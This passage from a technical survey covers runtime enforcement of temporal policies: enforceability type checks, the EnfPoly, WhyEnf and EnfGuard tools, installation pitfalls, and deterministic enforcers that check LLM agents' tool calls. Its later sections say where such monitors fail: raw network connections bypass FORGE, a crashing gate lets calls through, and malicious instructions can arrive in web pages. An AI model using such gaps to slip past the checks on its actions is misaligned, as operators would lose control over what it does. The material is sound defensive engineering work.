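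The condition on $\exists x$ ensures that the enforcer can determine which values of $x$ to deal with. A policy requiring the system to notify every user who has registered meets the condition, because the trace contains their names. If the policy instead covered every conceivable user name, it would fail, because the enforcer would have to cause infinitely many notices.

The enforcer can't change what happened at an earlier step, so a formula about the previous step has neither type.

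### Typing the deletion and lawfulness policies

Written with only the operators in the table, the deletion policy is:

$$\neg\,\Diamond\,\exists c,d,u.\ \big(\mathit{request}(c,d,u)\land\neg\,\Diamond_{\le 30}\,\mathit{delete}(c,d,u)\big)$$

It never happens, in other words, that a user $u$ requests the deletion of an item $d$ in category $c$ and no deletion follows within 30 days. The enforcer can cause deletions and can only observe requests. From the inside out, the types are:

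| Part of the formula | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathit{delete}(c,d,u)$ | C | the enforcer can cause deletions |
| $\Diamond_{\le 30}\,\mathit{delete}(c,d,u)$ | C | the limit is finite |
| $\neg\,\Diamond_{\le 30}\,\mathit{delete}(c,d,u)$ | S | negation swaps the types |
| $\mathit{request}(c,d,u)\land\neg\,\Diamond_{\le 30}\,\mathit{delete}(c,d,u)$ | S | the second part has type S |
| $\exists c,d,u.\,(\dots)$ | S | the request supplies all three values |
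| $\Diamond\,\exists c,d,u.\,(\dots)$ | S | type S needs no limit |
| $\neg\,\Diamond\,\exists c,d,u.\,(\dots)$ | C | negation swaps the types |

The request has no type, but the conjunction needs only one part that the enforcer can make false. If the enforcer couldn't cause deletions, neither part would have a type, and the policy would fail.

The lawfulness policy has a similar form, where "once" means "now or at some earlier step":

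$$\neg\,\Diamond\,\exists c,d,u.\ \big(\mathit{use}(c,d,u)\land\neg\,\mathsf{once}\,(\mathit{consent}(u,c)\lor\mathit{ground}(u,d))\big)$$

This time, the first part of the conjunction, $\mathit{use}(c,d,u)$, has type S because the enforcer can suppress a use, so the whole conjunction has type S too. The use supplies the three values, and the last two steps are the same as before. The types of consent and legal grounds don't matter, because the enforcer only has to observe them. A stricter policy that also accounts for users withdrawing their consent passes for the same reason.

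If someone marks use as only observable, the lawfulness policy fails, and the type checker suggests making either use suppressible or consent or legal grounds causable. Marking consent as causable is the labeling mistake discussed earlier, which lets the enforcer record consent that nobody gave. Basin, Hublet and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanizing Privacy by Design*, likewise say that an enforcer must never cause consent events, so an engineer has to judge which suggestions make sense.

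### What passing the check guarantees

Hublet and colleagues prove that their enforcer is sound for any policy that passes the type check. A policy that fails may still be enforceable. For example, suppose a policy requires that at every step someone either knocks on a door or doesn't. Every run satisfies this policy, so an enforcer can uphold it by doing nothing. But if the enforcer can only observe knocks, the policy fails the check because neither "knock" nor "not knock" has a type. Rewriting the formula can help in such cases, though the undecidability result means no procedure can find the right rewriting for every enforceable policy.

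Soundness doesn't imply transparency. Suppose that after each alarm, either the system must call a guard immediately or someone must eventually reset the alarm. The enforcer can call a guard but can't reset the alarm. This policy passes the check, and the enforcer upholds it by calling a guard at every alarm that nobody has already reset, since it can't predict whether someone will reset the alarm later. It therefore intervenes in some runs that would have complied anyway. No enforcer can uphold this policy transparently, because Hublet and colleagues prove that every policy with a transparent enforcer is a safety property, and this policy isn't one.

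For all policies that pass, the enforcer is provably transparent for the stricter safety property it actually enforces, which in this example requires a call at every such alarm. For a smaller class of formulas, the stricter property is the same as the original, so the enforcer is fully transparent. Formulas belong to this class if they meet extra conditions. For example, when the enforcer makes a conjunction false through one part, the other part must not depend on the future. The deletion and lawfulness policies are both in this class.

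### Three generations of tools

Hublet and colleagues built three enforcers for this logic. EnfPoly (2022) only reacts to what the system reports, so it can enforce the lawfulness policy but not the deletion policy. WhyEnf (2024) was the first proactive enforcer for first-order policies. EnfGuard (2025) adds functions, named definitions and *aggregations*, which compute counts, sums or averages over many actions. One of its policies requires an alert when a data center's count of unplanned server reboots in the past 30 minutes is a statistical outlier.

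If a policy uses a function to require that the system issue an invoice numbered $n+1$ whenever it issues one numbered $n$, a single invoice would force the enforcer to cause infinitely many others. Hublet and colleagues therefore added a restriction to the typing rules on how a policy may compute the values in caused actions, so that one command can't trigger an endless series. Anyone who writes a custom function must declare whether it can keep producing new values and make sure that it always finishes.

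The 2025 evaluation used 39 policies in six groups. They covered data protection (in two versions), a mobile data collection campaign run by Nokia, a large distributed computing platform, fraud detection and outlier detection. Some logs were real and others synthetic, and the Nokia log contained almost 9.5 million events. EnfGuard supported all 39 policies, WhyEnf 17 and EnfPoly 7. Someone also had to rewrite policies by hand into a form EnfPoly accepts.

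### How fast the tools decide

The first comparison, in 2022, tested EnfPoly against GREP, the tool that delays actions. It used three small policies without variables, because GREP can't handle them, and random traces of 5,000 time units each. EnfPoly took 40% to 90% less time on two of the policies. On the third, GREP was up to 20% faster when actions were frequent. EnfPoly's memory use stayed constant, while GREP's grew throughout each run. But the tools don't do quite the same job, because EnfPoly drops an early action that GREP would hold and release later. Hublet and colleagues also had to change the policies slightly, because the originals weren't enforceable by EnfPoly's definition.

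To test WhyEnf, Hublet and colleagues replayed a real log of 5,630 events over 515 days at increasing speeds. They checked whether the slowest decision still took less time than one accelerated day. At 400,000 times the original speed, when a day lasts about a fifth of a second, WhyEnf kept up with all six policies it could enforce. The slowest decision, for the policy on withdrawn consent, took 96 milliseconds. For the deletion policy, WhyEnf handled about 600 events per second and never took longer than 19 milliseconds to decide.

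In 2025, Hublet and colleagues ran all three tools on the same data protection log with a newer computer. The table gives the average number of events per second at the fastest replay each tool could follow, with the slowest decision in brackets:

| Policy | EnfPoly | WhyEnf | EnfGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | 6,480 (1 ms) | 810 (4.4 ms) | 1,619 (2 ms) |
| Consent, with withdrawal | 6,480 (1 ms) | 101 (30 ms) | 1,619 (2 ms) |
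| Deletion within 30 days | not supported | 3,238 (1 ms) | 3,238 (2 ms) |
| The largest formula | not supported | 25 (110 ms) | 810 (3 ms) |

EnfGuard's advantage over WhyEnf is greatest on the largest formula. It has no advantage on the deletion policy, and it was slower than WhyEnf on some small policies for the Nokia log. EnfPoly is still the fastest on the policies it supports, so a team whose policies contain no deadlines may not need the newer tools.

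EnfGuard handled over 1,000 events per second on many simple policies across all six groups, and reached about 14,000 at most. With frequent aggregations or commands, the rate fell to between 20 and 200. On one policy for the distributed computing platform, it couldn't keep up in real time.

More seriously, WhyEnf gave incorrect results in test cases on two of the Nokia policies, even though Hublet and colleagues had proved its algorithm sound. Such a proof doesn't cover every line of the program that implements the algorithm, so an engineer should test an enforcer on known violations before relying on it.

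The replays measure how quickly the tools decide, but not whether a system would carry out the commands in time. Hublet and colleagues didn't have access to the system behind the data protection log, and the log contained only eight deletion requests. Tests on working software have been more limited. Basin and colleagues report that enforcing user-defined privacy policies with EnfPoly in three web applications added at most 15 milliseconds of delay, and that an extended version for six data protection requirements added at most 10 milliseconds.

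Proactive enforcement also applies to hybrid systems, which combine discrete steps with continuous change, such as a controller and the machine it controls. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) describes an enforcer that observes inputs at regular ticks and can suppress, delay or insert outputs. It can also insert an output between two ticks, whereas WhyEnf and EnfGuard issue their proactive commands just before a tick. Under the paper's definition, the enforcer may not insert anything during an interval in which the existing output would already comply.

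### Deadlines on someone else's action

In its evaluation, WhyEnf rejected one data protection policy, called "minimization", which requires the system to eventually use every item of data it collects. The enforcer can prevent a use but can't cause one, so it can't make the system comply if an item goes unused, and adding a deadline wouldn't change that.

The same obstacle arises whenever a deadline applies to another party. Another policy in the evaluation requires the system to notify a partner organization within 30 days when a user requests deletion of data the system has shared with that partner. WhyEnf can enforce this by causing the notice. But the user presumably wants the partner to delete its copy within 30 days, and the enforcer can't cause that. At best it can observe the partner's confirmation. If none has arrived by the last day, the enforcer can't prevent the violation.

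An enforcer that controlled sharing could avoid the obligation by never sharing data. If the organization has to share data, it can only set deadlines for its own side. The enforcer could notify the partner on the day of the request, send a reminder after 20 days, and suppress all further sharing with that partner until the confirmation arrives. These measures are enforceable and give the partner a reason to comply, but the partner can still keep the data.

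## Checking that an installed enforcer has the control it assumes

An engineer can tell from the labels that an enforcer has no power over a partner's copy of the data. It is harder to notice when an installed enforcer lacks control that its labels say it has. A proof of enforceability concerns only the trace that the enforcer sees. For the system to comply as well, four things must be true:

- The enforcer sees actions in the order in which they happen.
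- The system and the enforcer finish each exchange before the clock ticks.
- Every report matches what the program does, and every command has the effect the enforcer expects.
- The enforcer sees every action on which its decisions depend.

Hublet and colleagues take the first two conditions from Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt (2024).

### A failure between the check and the login

Suppose a server requests permission from its enforcer before each login. No failure has occurred recently, so the enforcer approves a login. A failure then occurs, and a moment later the server carries out the approved login.

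| Step | Trace the enforcer has seen | Trace the server has produced |
|---|---|---|
| The enforcer approves the login | login | empty |
| A failure occurs | login, failure | failure |
| The server carries out the login | login, failure | failure, login |

The enforcer's trace complies with the login rule, but the server's trace violates it. The proof that the login rule is enforceable doesn't cover this case. Basin and colleagues compare the system and the enforcer to two processes that take each action together, so nothing can happen between the check and the action.

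To get the same effect on a real server, an engineer has to make the check and the login *atomic*, meaning that no action that could change the decision can come between them. If the failures are failed login attempts, a lock is enough. The server takes the lock before the check and releases it after the login, so it can't process another attempt in between.

A lock can't delay a disk failure. The engineer can have the server check for new failures immediately before the login, but this only shortens the time between the check and the login, and a disk can still fail in that time. Alternatively, the rule could count a failure from the moment the server records it, since the lock can keep the server from recording a failure between the check and the login. This rule is slightly weaker than the original because it permits a login just after a failure that the server hasn't recorded yet.

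The gap between the check and the checked action matters only if an action the enforcer can observe but not control can make a permitted action forbidden. A clock tick between the check and a login is harmless, because the passage of time never makes a login less acceptable. But if a user withdraws consent after the enforcer has approved a use of her data and before the program reads it, the read is no longer permitted.

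Reports can also arrive in the wrong order when several machines send them over a network. Tools that only check compliance can cope with this. Klaedtke (2024) presents *POLÍMON*, a tool that accepts reports out of order and announces a violation as soon as a report reveals one. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) handles delayed and lost messages with a logic that has a third truth value for "not yet known". An enforcer, however, has to answer a login request before the missing report arrives. If it refuses whenever a report might be missing, it remains sound but blocks some permitted logins.

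### How long a tick has to be

Hublet and colleagues state the speed condition as an inequality. The time $t$ between two clock ticks must satisfy

$$t > \delta_S + 2\,\delta_{S\leftrightarrow E} + \delta_E$$

Here $\delta_S$ is the time the system needs to prepare its report and carry out the enforcer's reply, $\delta_{S\leftrightarrow E}$ is the time a message takes to travel between them, and $\delta_E$ is the time the enforcer needs to decide. The message time counts twice because the report goes to the enforcer and the reply comes back.

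Suppose these times are 2, 3 and 5 milliseconds. An exchange then takes 2 + 2 × 3 + 5 = 13 milliseconds, so a tick must be longer than that. If the server holds a lock during each exchange, it can handle at most about 76 logins per second.

All three times are worst cases. If a busy network sometimes takes 10 milliseconds to deliver a message, the total rises to 27 milliseconds. An enforcer with a 20-millisecond tick would then fail occasionally, even if the average exchange took 13 milliseconds. If several reports arrive within one tick, the time they spend waiting also counts toward the enforcer's latency.

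When an exchange takes too long, the timestamps in the enforcer's trace are wrong. The enforcer may order a deletion just before the deadline and record it as on time, although the system carries it out after the tick. With ticks a day apart, the inequality is easy to satisfy, but the enforcer still has to send its command early enough. If erasing an item from every database takes two hours, a command sent at 11 p.m. is too late for a midnight deadline.

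The replay tests of WhyEnf and EnfGuard measured only the enforcer's own latency, so an engineer has to measure the other two times on the installed system. The worst case can also be slower than the slowest decision in a test.

### Connecting the policy to the program

Policies refer to abstract actions such as "use of personal data", while programs perform concrete operations such as reading a database field. *Instrumentation* is the code that reports these operations to the enforcer as actions and turns the enforcer's commands back into operations.

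In 2022, an attacker stole the personal data of about a third of Australia's population from the telecommunications company Optus. *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement* (Hublet, Basin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company had an access control mechanism, but because of a coding error, an old interface reachable from the internet never called it. The mechanism could have made the right decision about every request it received and still missed the attack.

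Hublet and colleagues' model therefore splits the enforcer into two parts. The *decision point* applies the policy, and the *enforcement point* contains the instrumentation. A separate specification, the *mediator*, defines which operations count as which actions. They call the operations "actions" and the policy's actions "events". For Optus, the mediator would count a request through either the old or the new interface as an access, but the enforcement point reported only requests through the new one.

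Suppose a social network may use a user's data only with her consent, and the program tries to write to her record without it. The enforcement point intercepts the write and reports a use. The decision point suppresses the use, so the enforcement point drops the write. If the user had consented, the enforcement point would have needed to store the fact that the operation was a write, because reads also count as uses.

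Developers have to guarantee that the enforcement point is sound. Let $\sigma$ be the trace of actions that the decision point has approved, $\rho$ the sequence of operations that the program has performed, and $I$ the mediator. The enforcement point is sound if, at every moment,

$$I(\rho)\in\mathrm{pre}(\sigma)$$

The actions that happened must form a prefix of the approved trace. Hublet and colleagues prove that the program then complies with the policy if the decision point only produces traces whose prefixes all comply. No weaker condition is enough in general, because for any unsound enforcement point, there is a policy and a correct decision point with which some program violates the policy.

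For transparency, the enforcement point must also report exactly the actions that the mediator specifies. If the decision point changes nothing, the program must perform its original operation.

### Errors that the developers can tolerate

Reporting exactly the right actions is difficult, but compliance often requires less. If the enforcement point reports a use that never happened, the enforcer may block something harmless, but it won't allow a violation. A use that goes unreported is much more serious. For consent it is the other way round:

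| Action | Error that can't cause a violation | Error that developers must rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Use | reporting a use that didn't happen | missing a use |
| Consent | missing a consent | reporting a consent that nobody gave |
| Withdrawal of consent | reporting a withdrawal that nobody made | missing a withdrawal |
| Deletion request | reporting a request that nobody made | missing a request |
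| Deletion | missing a deletion | reporting a deletion that didn't happen |

The errors in the middle column can still do damage. A false deletion request satisfies the policy but makes the enforcer erase data that the user wanted to keep.

Hublet and colleagues turn their conditions into a checklist for developers, who have to check that the enforcement point has code to carry out every command the decision point may send, and that this code has the intended effect. For example, an order to suppress a use must not lead to another operation that counts as a use. Developers also have to check that the instrumentation matches the mediator exactly or, if they need only compliance, that it has none of the errors in the right-hand column.

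### What the evaluation found

To test the approach, Hublet and colleagues wrote InstrLib, a library that connects Python programs to EnfGuard. They applied it to Minitwitter, a micro-blogging application with 435 lines of Python. One rule allowed personal data to be used for marketing only with consent, and the other required a user's data to be deleted within one minute of a request.

The instrumentation took about 40 lines in the application's existing files and about 50 in a new one. Response times were measured with between 100 and a million posts in the database, and each measurement was repeated 20 times. The enforcer added at most 12 milliseconds to the three functions that were also measured without it. With a million posts, for instance, displaying the timeline took 75 milliseconds with the enforcer and 66 without it.

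They then went through the checklist by hand. Among other things, they checked that the buttons for withdrawing consent and requesting deletion led to instrumented code, that every field with personal data reported reads and writes, and that the developers had marked every marketing function as such. No program could do all of this, because the mediator was an informal description in English.

The code in the paper's appendix doesn't fully pass this check. It reports a consent when the user accepts in the banner but never reports a withdrawal, so an enforcer running this code would keep allowing marketing after a user withdrew her consent. The printed deletion function removes posts and follower links but leaves the name and email address in the user's account. The paper describes withdrawals as covered, so the version that Hublet and colleagues tested may differ from the printed one. Still,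 if 90 lines of code written to demonstrate correct instrumentation can have such gaps, a manual audit of a large application will probably miss some. Hublet and colleagues leave large applications to future work.

### Actions the enforcer can't see

Even perfect instrumentation can't report an action that leaves no evidence in the program. Supervisory control theory studies this problem as *partial observation*. A supervisor that misses some actions has to base its decisions on the ones it observes, so *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors* (2026) defines a supervisor as a function of its observations. It must therefore make the same decision after any two traces that look the same to it.

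Suppose the server's enforcer can't see failures. Before the first login, it can't distinguish these two situations:

| What has happened | What the enforcer has seen | Does the rule permit a login now? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | yes |
| a failure | nothing | no |

An enforcer that allows the login isn't sound, and one that refuses it isn't transparent. Waiting doesn't help, because another failure may have just occurred, so a sound enforcer would have to refuse every login. The rule is unenforceable here only because the enforcer can't see failures.

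Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, give the general condition. Let $\pi(s)$ be what remains of a trace $s$ after one removes the actions the supervisor can't see. As before, $L$ contains the traces the system can produce and $\overline{K}$ the prefixes of those the engineer wants to allow. $K$ is *observable* if, for all traces $s$ and $s'$ in $\overline{K}$ with $\pi(s)=\pi(s')$ and every action $a$,

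$$sa\in\overline{K}\ \text{ and }\ s'a\in L\ \Rightarrow\ s'a\in\overline{K}$$

In the example, $s$ is the empty trace, $s'$ is a single failure and $a$ is a login. A similar requirement applies to completed tasks. A supervisor that allows exactly $K$ and avoids dead ends exists if and only if $K$ is observable and controllable.

An unseen action is harmless if it never changes the enforcer's decision. For example, the enforcer for the login rule doesn't need to see deliveries. Schmidt's lecture notes describe a program that tests observability in polynomial time by following pairs of traces that look alike. If the engineer tests a simplified model, two of its traces may look alike even though the corresponding traces of the real system don't. *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (2026) studies a condition that rules this out.

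Deadlines raise the same difficulty. Lin and Wonham (1995), in *Supervisory control of timed discrete-event systems under partial observation*, extended observability to supervisors that can force actions as well as block them. Suppose a user's data must be deleted within 30 days of her request, but she can send the request by letter and nobody enters the letters into the system. To be sure of meeting every deadline, the enforcer would have to delete each item within 30 days of collecting it, whether or not anyone had asked.

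When a policy isn't observable, there may be no single best stricter policy. Suppose nobody may log in after a maintenance job has started. The enforcer gets no report when the job starts, but it can ban the job and allow logins, or ban logins and allow the job. Each option permits runs that the other forbids, and allowing both would let someone log in after the job has started.

Cai and colleagues solve this by comparing look-alike traces across a fixed set of traces, including ones the stricter policy would forbid. Under this stronger condition, called *relative observability*, a largest stricter policy always exists. For the maintenance job, that policy is the ban on logins. An engineer who would rather ban the job must choose that separately.

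### Tests for an installed enforcer

To find these faults, the tester needs a record independent of the enforcer, such as the database's log or a list of the actions performed during the test. The enforcer's own log may show a compliant trace even when the system has broken the policy.

| What to check | Test | Symptom of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Pause the server after the enforcer approves a login, and trigger a failure before the login runs. | The two records list the failure and the login in opposite orders. |
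| Speed | Run the system under its heaviest load with a slow network, and order an action just before a tick. | The enforcer's log shows the action before the deadline, but the database shows it afterwards. |
| Missing reports | Use personal data through every interface, including old ones. | The database shows a use that the enforcer's log lacks. |
| False reports | Open and close the consent banner without accepting. | The enforcer's log shows a consent that nobody gave. |
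| Commands | Have the enforcer suppress a use and cause a deletion, then inspect the data. | The program still used the data, or some of the data remains after the deletion. |
| Unseen actions | Perform two runs that differ only in one action that should change the enforcer's decision. | The enforcer's log is the same for both runs, and so is its decision. |

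## Enforcers around AI agents that use tools

In an AI agent, a language model chooses the next step but can't carry it out. To issue a refund, for example, the model writes a *tool call*, which names a tool and gives its arguments. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model. An enforcer can check each call before the tool runs, much like Schneider's execution monitor.

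*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may issue refunds only after an approval and only up to 42 dollars. If the model proposes a refund of 50 dollars, the enforcer blocks the call and returns a short explanation so the model can propose something else. The enforcer is an ordinary program with no language model in it. It returns the same result whenever the trace is the same, and a message that misleads the model doesn't change the limit.

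### Sorting an agent's actions

The enforcer controls only some of the actions in such a system:

| Action | Can the enforcer prevent it? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The agent calls a tool | yes, if the call goes through the check | suppressible |
| A tool's result reaches the model | yes, if results go through the check | suppressible |
| The agent sends the user a text reply | only if replies go through the check too | depends on the installation |
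| The user sends a message | no | only observable |
| The clock ticks | no | only observable |
| Another person or program changes a record | no | only observable |
| A call that the enforcer has allowed takes effect | no | only observable |

Xiao and colleagues make a similar distinction in their model. The agent chooses which tools to call, with which arguments and how often, while its environment determines tool results, user input, permissions and what other agents do.

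Some calls, such as one that sends a prewritten message, may also be causable, meaning that the enforcer can make them itself. A call isn't causable if the enforcer can only ask the model to make it, because the model may do something else.

A tool first acts on the world, and then its output goes to the model. An enforcer can withhold the output, but as Xiao and colleagues point out, this doesn't undo what the tool did. Withholding works when the harm would come from the model reading the output, as with a web page that contains malicious instructions. For harm caused by the tool's action, it may make things worse, because an agent that never learns that its payment went through may pay again. The enforcer therefore has to check rules about a tool's effects before the tool runs, using the call's arguments and the current state of the database.

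If the agent works in an isolated copy of a system, its operator may be able to restore an earlier state. This brings back deleted files but doesn't recall emails the agent has already sent.

### How five recent enforcers decide

Between December 2025 and September 2026, five groups published enforcers of this kind. The simplest, from *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026), consists of four short checks, called *gates*, for an airline's customer-service agent. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, even if the airline's policy forbids it, and report no error. Before a tool changes a booking, a gate reads the database and applies one rule. One gate refuses cancellations that the fare, timing or insurance doesn't allow, and another refuses any change to the number of passengers. Only one of the four depends on the agent's history, requiring the agent to have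 read a record before changing it.

The other four systems keep a longer history and accept policies in a formal language. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which can require that the agent identify a customer before it opens an order, and that the order belong to that customer. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, checks whether the trace would still comply with the proposed call added. If it wouldn't, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. It can discard just part of a call when the model's internal probabilities are accessible, but with commercial models it has to prompt again.

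*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which stores a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with an arrow from one item to another wherever the first may have influenced the second. Under one of its rules, FORGE blocks an email to an outside recipient if the email depends on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file. It finds such dependencies by following the arrows back through any number of steps.

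*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) enforces the rules in the documentation of *skills*, reusable packages of instructions and scripts for agents. A language model translates these rules into formal ones, and a solver checks the trace against them. A rule can require two steps to concern the same object. In one run, an agent estimated a camera's motion, used the unchecked estimate to find moving objects in a dashcam video, and validated only the final output. VIGIL detects that the agent skipped the required check of the estimate.

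Xiao and colleagues built the newest system, ContrAgent. Its policies are *contracts*, which pair an assumption about the environment with a guarantee the agent must meet when the assumption holds. In principle, ContrAgent refuses a call when no continuation could meet the contract, as the enforcer in Basin and colleagues' theorem does. In practice, it simplifies the remaining requirements after each step and refuses only when they reduce to "false", which can happen too late. For example, a call might leave the agent obliged to send a receipt but forbidden to send any more messages. No continuation satisfies both requirements, but the checker may not detect this until the agent tries to send the receipt.

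| System | What it can refuse | What it only records or reads | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates, Reddy and colleagues | calls that change bookings | the database and earlier reads | a forbidden change doesn't happen if a gate recognizes it |
| Agent-C, Kamath and colleagues | tool calls | tool outputs and the state of the tools | it detects every noncompliant call before the call runs |
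| FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues | tool calls and web requests | messages, results and their dependencies | no action that the policy denies runs |
| VIGIL, Li and colleagues | calls that break a prohibition or lack a precondition | earlier calls and their outputs | the verdict is correct for the recorded trace and the formal policy |
| ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues | tool calls, and the delivery of inputs and results | permissions and other agents' actions | the same trace always gets the same verdict |

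These guarantees depend on the installation, as they did for the other enforcers. Palumbo and colleagues say theirs hold only if every relevant action passes through the check before it takes effect and the recorded facts are accurate. Code that opens a raw network connection bypasses FORGE. VIGIL doesn't record what happens inside a script that the agent runs. If one of the airline gates crashes, the call goes ahead. Reddy and colleagues chose this so that a faulty gate wouldn't block valid calls, but a crash can therefore let a violation through.

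### Requirements that are still open

Blocking an agent's calls can't make it take an action that a policy still requires. Agent-C can express the rule that an agent must close every file it opens. If a file is still open when the model tries to end the session, Agent-C ends the session with an error. VIGIL also judges outstanding requirements at the end of the run. ContrAgent reminds the agent as soon as a requirement arises and again at the end of the session, and records a violation if the agent still doesn't act.

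In all three systems, the enforcer detects the omission and may prompt the model, but it can't guarantee that the agent acts.

FORGE avoids the problem by restricting the form of its rules. Each rule allows or denies a proposed action based on what has already happened. If every proposed action goes through the check, FORGE can always block the violating step. The rules are therefore enforceable by construction, but they can't require a later action. The difficulty is now in translating requirements from plain language, because a team that starts with "every customer receives an answer" has to notice that no rule of this form expresses it.

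### Checking the policy before the agent runs

Before using its contracts, ContrAgent checks that some behavior of the agent could satisfy each contract, that some environment could meet each assumption, and that the contracts don't conflict with each other. A policy can pass all these checks and still be unenforceable. For example, a rule that the agent must answer a request within an hour is consistent, because the agent can do so, but it fails the test for enforcement by blocking. Xiao and colleagues separate the agent's choices from the environment's, which is the information a test for enforceability needs, but they don't describe such a test.

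Neither Li and colleagues nor Reddy and colleagues describe a way to check whether a policy is enforceable. VIGIL checks that a translated rule refers only to things that occur in the recorded run. Reddy and colleagues compare each gate's refusals with the benchmark's correct solutions, which reveals faulty gates. Palumbo and colleagues describe checks for contradictory or redundant rules and for the conditions under which a sensitive action would be blocked. Agent-C's solver query covers one trace and one proposed call, so it doesn't establish whether the policy is enforceable in general.

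### Applying the criterion to agent policies

For typical agent policies, the verdict depends on which step would break the rule:

| Policy | Step that breaks it | Can blocking enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| No refund before an approval | the refund | yes |
| At most two transfers | the third transfer | yes |
| No sending after reading untrusted content until the user reconfirms | the sending | yes |
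| The model never reads card numbers | the delivery of a result | yes, if results go through the check |
| Every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation | the end of the session | no |
| Every request is answered within an hour | a clock tick | no |

For the third rule, the enforcer has to remember only whether the model has read untrusted content since the user's last confirmation:

| Action | Unconfirmed content before? | Decision | Unconfirmed content after? |
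|---|---|---|---|
| the agent sends a message | no | allow | no |
| the model reads an untrusted web page | no | allow | yes |
| the agent sends a message | yes | refuse | yes |
| the user reconfirms | yes | record | no |
| the agent sends a message | no | allow | no |

The user's confirmation can't break the rule, and neither can the arrival of untrusted content, so it doesn't matter that the enforcer can't control what the user does. As a formula, with $\mathsf{S}$ for "since", the rule is:

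$$\Box\,\big(\mathit{send}\rightarrow \neg\,\mathsf{once}\,\mathit{read}\ \lor\ (\neg\mathit{read}\ \mathsf{S}\ \mathit{confirm})\big)$$

The agent sends something only if the model has never read untrusted content, or if the user has confirmed and the model has read no untrusted content since then.

Xiao and colleagues include this policy among their examples, but the formula they print doesn't mention whether the model has read untrusted content. It requires a confirmation before the first message even if the model has read nothing untrusted. After that, it allows every message, whatever the model reads. The confirmation in their formula is also a tool call by the agent, so the enforcer should wait for the user's answer. Otherwise the agent could satisfy the rule just by asking.

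The rule about answering within an hour fails in the same way as the delivery rule, and no stricter rule helps, because users send requests without the enforcer's permission. An enforcer that can send messages could reply after 59 minutes that the company has received the request, but that would not answer it. If the enforcer can transfer a conversation to a human, the team could instead require that every request be answered or placed in a human's queue within an hour. The enforcer can uphold that rule if it has its own timer.

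The timer is essential. ContrAgent can read the time recorded with each event, but if it checks only when an event arrives, it can't detect that a deadline has passed until the next event. Palumbo and colleagues say that FORGE's policy language has no built-in notion of time, and suggest adding one so that rules can include time limits.

A rule can also set a deadline in the agent's own steps, such as requiring the first call after a refund to send a receipt. ContrAgent can refuse every other call until the agent sends the receipt, but the user might close the session right after the refund. ContrAgent's logic counts such a session as a violation, so the rule fails the test.

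A similar detail affects the refund contract at the start of this section. It forbids refunds before an approval, but it also requires an approval to occur. If a customer asks a question and leaves, the session ends in a violation even though the agent refunded nothing. In another example, Xiao and colleagues avoid this problem by adding an alternative for sessions without refunds.

### Several agents under one policy

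Suppose a rule allows two agents a combined total of two transfers a day. If both agents' calls go through one enforcer, it can block the third transfer and so enforce the rule. If the second agent belongs to another company and the enforcer learns of its transfers only from a bank statement, that agent can break the rule at any time.

The first company can then enforce only a weaker rule, under which its own agent makes no transfer once two have occurred that day. Alternatively, each company can limit its own agent to one transfer a day, but the joint limit holds only if both do.

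Even with a shared check, simultaneous calls can cause errors. FORGE waits until it has received every event that may have influenced a proposed call. This is enough for rules about influence, but two transfers proposed at the same moment don't influence each other. If the limit is two transfers and one has already occurred, both checks may count only that one and allow both new transfers, for a total of three. To enforce a joint limit, the enforcer has to count and admit calls one at a time.

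Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a system in which five specialized agents search drug labels for links between medicines and health problems. An agent needs a supervisor's approval from the current session before it queries the label database. In 15 trials without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorized queries. With FORGE they made none, and each agent whose query was refused obtained approval and tried again. The system gave the correct answer in all 15 trials both with and without FORGE. The average time per trial rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds with FORGE. All of the agents' queries went through the check, so these results don't apply to an outside agent with its own access to the database.

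### What the experiments measure

Refusing calls could be expected to make agents less useful, but in several live tests they completed more tasks:

| Enforcer | Benchmark and agent | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | τ²-bench airline, GPT-4o mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Gates | τ²-bench airline, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| FORGE | τ²-bench airline, average of three models | 74.7% | 81.5% |
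| FORGE | τ²-bench retail, average of three models | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Agent-C | τ-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| Agent-C | τ-bench, GPT-5 | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| ContrAgent | SOPBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91% | 90% |

τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench simulate customer service, with a language model playing the customer. Part of the improvement comes from how these tests define success. In the airline tests, the benchmark compares the final database with the correct one, so a forbidden cancellation counts as a failed task. Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures were wrong database states with no error message. When the enforcer refuses the forbidden change, the agent still has a chance to succeed. In the retail domain, the tools already refuse many invalid calls themselves, and gates brought no improvement on the eight tasks tested.

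The improvement with GPT-4o mini held up in a second experiment with three times as many trials per task. The result for GPT-5.2 is less certain, because Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat it and its confidence interval almost includes zero.

Nearly all of the gates' benefit came from the one for cancellations, which was right in all 161 of its refusals. The baggage gate was right in only 2 of its 42 refusals. A deterministic check can be consistently wrong, so each rule needs its own audit. The cancellation gate was especially useful in a task where the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation, because the gate relies on the database and not on what the customer says. Agents solved this task in all 16 attempts with the gates and in at most one of 16 without them.

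A refusal doesn't guarantee that the agent recovers. In another airline task, the agent kept running into refusals and failed all five attempts.

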